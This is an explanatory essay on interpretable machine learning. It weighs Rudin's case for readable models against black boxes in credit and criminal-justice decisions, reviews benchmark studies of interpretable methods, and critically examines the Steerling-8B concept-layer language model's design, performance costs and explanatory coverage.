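The credit example shows how a simple model gets into the set. Suppose 49% of applicants have both a short history and high credit use, 49% have neither, 1% have only a short history, and 1% have only high credit use. One lender refuses anyone to whom the product model gives two points, and another refuses anyone with a short history. The two rules disagree only about the 1% with a short history and low credit use, so their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. The second lender can ignore credit use and the interaction. But only the second lender refuses that 1%, so the choice between two rules with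 similar accuracy can still matter a great deal to a few people.

The second step is a conjecture. Rudin supports it by observing that on many datasets, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines are about equally accurate although they compute very different functions. This suggests that the set of accurate models is large and varied. Lesia Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that when outcomes are partly random, a complicated model gains little from its extra detail, so a simple model is more likely to match its accuracy. Whether someone repays a loan or reoffends depends on many events that nobody has recorded, so this reasoning favours readable models in the decisions that concern Rudin most.

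Replacing a complex model works less well when the outcome depends on a precise combination of many inputs and contains little noise. Suppose 20 independent facts are each equally likely to be true or false, and the right answer is 1 when an odd number are true and 0 otherwise. No additive model that combines curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs can do better than guessing. Photographs and text are less extreme, but the meaning of a pixel or a word still depends heavily on those around it. Fleisher notes that many developers think neural networks have a clear advantage in recognising images, translating and playing games.

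Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. A rule list predicts that someone will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise the list predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Objections to the list are also easy to state, because anyone can see that it makes different predictions for a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman who both have no record.

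### What the benchmarks show

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest comparison of readable models so far. They began with a public collection of 450 datasets and removed artificial ones, those with too many missing values, and classification tasks with more than two possible answers. They tested nine methods on the 137 remaining datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on the 79 with yes/no outcomes. With repeated tuning, this took more than 700,000 training runs.

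For numerical outcomes, two methods usually performed best. They were the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can include interactions between pairs of variables, and symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits the data. Characteristics of a dataset, such as how close its relationships were to linear, helped to predict which method would do best. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and the same characteristics were not useful for predicting which would be. A lender predicting whether people will repay therefore has to try several methods.

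Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce especially compact models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Rudin admits that readable models can take more computing and more expert effort to build, and suggests that companies have little reason to do so while they can sell a secret model.

All sixteen methods in the benchmark count as interpretable, so ranking them doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up a complex model. The third premise needs a comparison with complex models, and Billa and colleagues point to one by Kruschel and colleagues. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This is good evidence for the premise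 on tabular data, although an average over 20 datasets can hide large losses on a few, like the one in Cheon and colleagues' results for aircraft wing noise.

The premise also depends on what counts as readable. Billa and colleagues judge their methods mainly by accuracy because they see no objective way to compare the readability of, say, a formula and a set of curves. An additive model with 100 inputs and many pairwise terms may match a neural network's accuracy and still be too complex for an applicant or a judge to follow.

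Rudin makes two proposals that don't depend on settling this in general. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it would provide the missing comparison for each decision and let regulators decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

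### Steerling-8B

No known rule list can write an essay, so replacing a large language model means building another large network with some readable parts. Guide Labs tried this with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens by filling in hidden ones. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

Madsen and colleagues, the company's researchers, first built a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts. To check the concepts' names, the researchers showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but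 wrong concepts 2.72. The automatic names therefore seem sensible, but this test does not show whether Steerling uses the concepts as named.

For each token, most of the network works like an ordinary language model and produces a list of numbers, h. The concept layer then rewrites h as

h = k1·K1 + k2·K2 + … + u1·U1 + u2·U2 + … + ε.

Each K is a direction for a labelled concept, and k, between 0 and 1, is the concept's strength at that token. Each U is a direction for one of about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and u is that concept's strength. The remainder, ε, is what the concepts don't capture. After a second stage of training, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at a time.

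Each possible word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same parts. A score of 5 might consist of 2 points from "contract law", 1 from "formal tone", 1.5 from unlabelled concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. The concepts don't interact at this last step, just as the two facts don't interact in the sum model.

The split is always exact, but that alone is not much of an achievement. Because ε is defined as whatever is missing, the parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random directions. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder could make the split exact and practically empty. They therefore set five conditions that a model must meet, for stated kinds of explanation, before they call it inherently interpretable:

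| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output with the variables in the explanation | Word scores are sums over concepts |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention | Changing a concept's strength at the last step has a known effect |
| Validity | Training covered interventions of that kind | The model trains with hidden tokens and with concepts added on purpose |
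| Interpretation | Each variable's description matches what it encodes | The model trains on labelled passages |
| Coverage | The variables account for a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Training penalises the remainder and randomly drops some of it |

The first three conditions are about causes, and the last two are about meaning. A "legal advice" concept that also responded to formal language could meet the first three but fail the fourth.

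Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network. The guarantee covers only particular questions about an output.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained small models of two designs, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in hidden tokens. They built each with and without the layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. Ten times more computing reduced the prediction error of the best next-token models by about 13% without the layer and about 15% with it. For the design that fills in hidden tokens, the reductions were about 11% and 15%.

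This doesn't mean that concepts help a model learn. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As the researchers acknowledge, this puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale. The results do suggest that the layer doesn't hurt performance more as models grow. Steerling-8B's error was 2.72, a little worse than the 2.61 the researchers had predicted from the small models.

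Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with other developers' models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They averaged scores over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
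| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, which the paper rounds to within 10%. Their scores vary widely, and Steerling beats the two weakest but is nearly 16 points behind the strongest. The gap is larger for the instruction-following versions, where Steerling is 26% below the others' average of 45.4. All the competitors date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table gives little evidence of how such a design would compare with today's leading models.

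The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because Steerling also used less computing power. Its developers blame some low scores on including too little mathematics and code in the first stage of training and hiding too many tokens towards the end of that stage. The cleanest test would compare Steerling with a model of the same size, trained on the same data but without a concept layer.

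In one of their smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder to force every prediction through the concepts. Performance dropped so much that they kept the remainder. Steerling's capability therefore depends partly on leaving some of each prediction unexplained.

### What the concepts explain

By the paper's measure, the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling's word scores. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it would be the same whether the labelled ones contributed 80% or 5%. Only the labelled concepts have names a reader can understand, so an explanation that attributed most of a word's score to "unlabelled concept 61,204" would be almost useless to the person who asked for it, despite its good coverage.

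A language model rated how well each labelled concept's name matched the words the concept promotes most strongly. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so many names fit reasonably well but not exactly. This rating and three other measures of interpretability generally improved as the small models used more computing power. But in the last third of Steerling's first stage of training, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry more of the same information, and later training only partly reversed this.

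Madsen and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the text by adding a concept's direction inside the network. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. They then trained the model to respond, and the average score for how clearly the target concept appeared rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The combined score for concept and writing quality was 1.15, about the same as the earlier version scored when the researchers just put the concept's name and description in the prompt. So even when a concept is part of the final sum, people can have only modest control over what the model writes by adding it.

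Steerling also scores the words of a prompt, using integrated gradients with a hidden token as the baseline. Its training included hidden tokens, but not the points between the hidden token and the real word, which integrated gradients also evaluates. Integrated gradients also handles interactions between inputs poorly, and these scores share that weakness.

Madsen and colleagues also support their design with a fact that Rudin uses, that many equally accurate models exist. A post-hoc explanation may therefore depend on which of them training produced. A fixed list of concepts at least keeps the vocabulary for describing outputs the same across training runs, though two runs could still give the same sentence different concept strengths.

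Guide Labs builds interpretable models commercially and ran these evaluations itself. An outside team could test the concept layer by training a second model on the same passages with the concept labels shuffled. If the shuffled version scored as well on coverage, coverage would reflect the layer's design rather than anything a reader can use. The team could also ask people to predict, from the labelled concepts alone, how removing one would change Steerling's next word, then check the predictions against the model.
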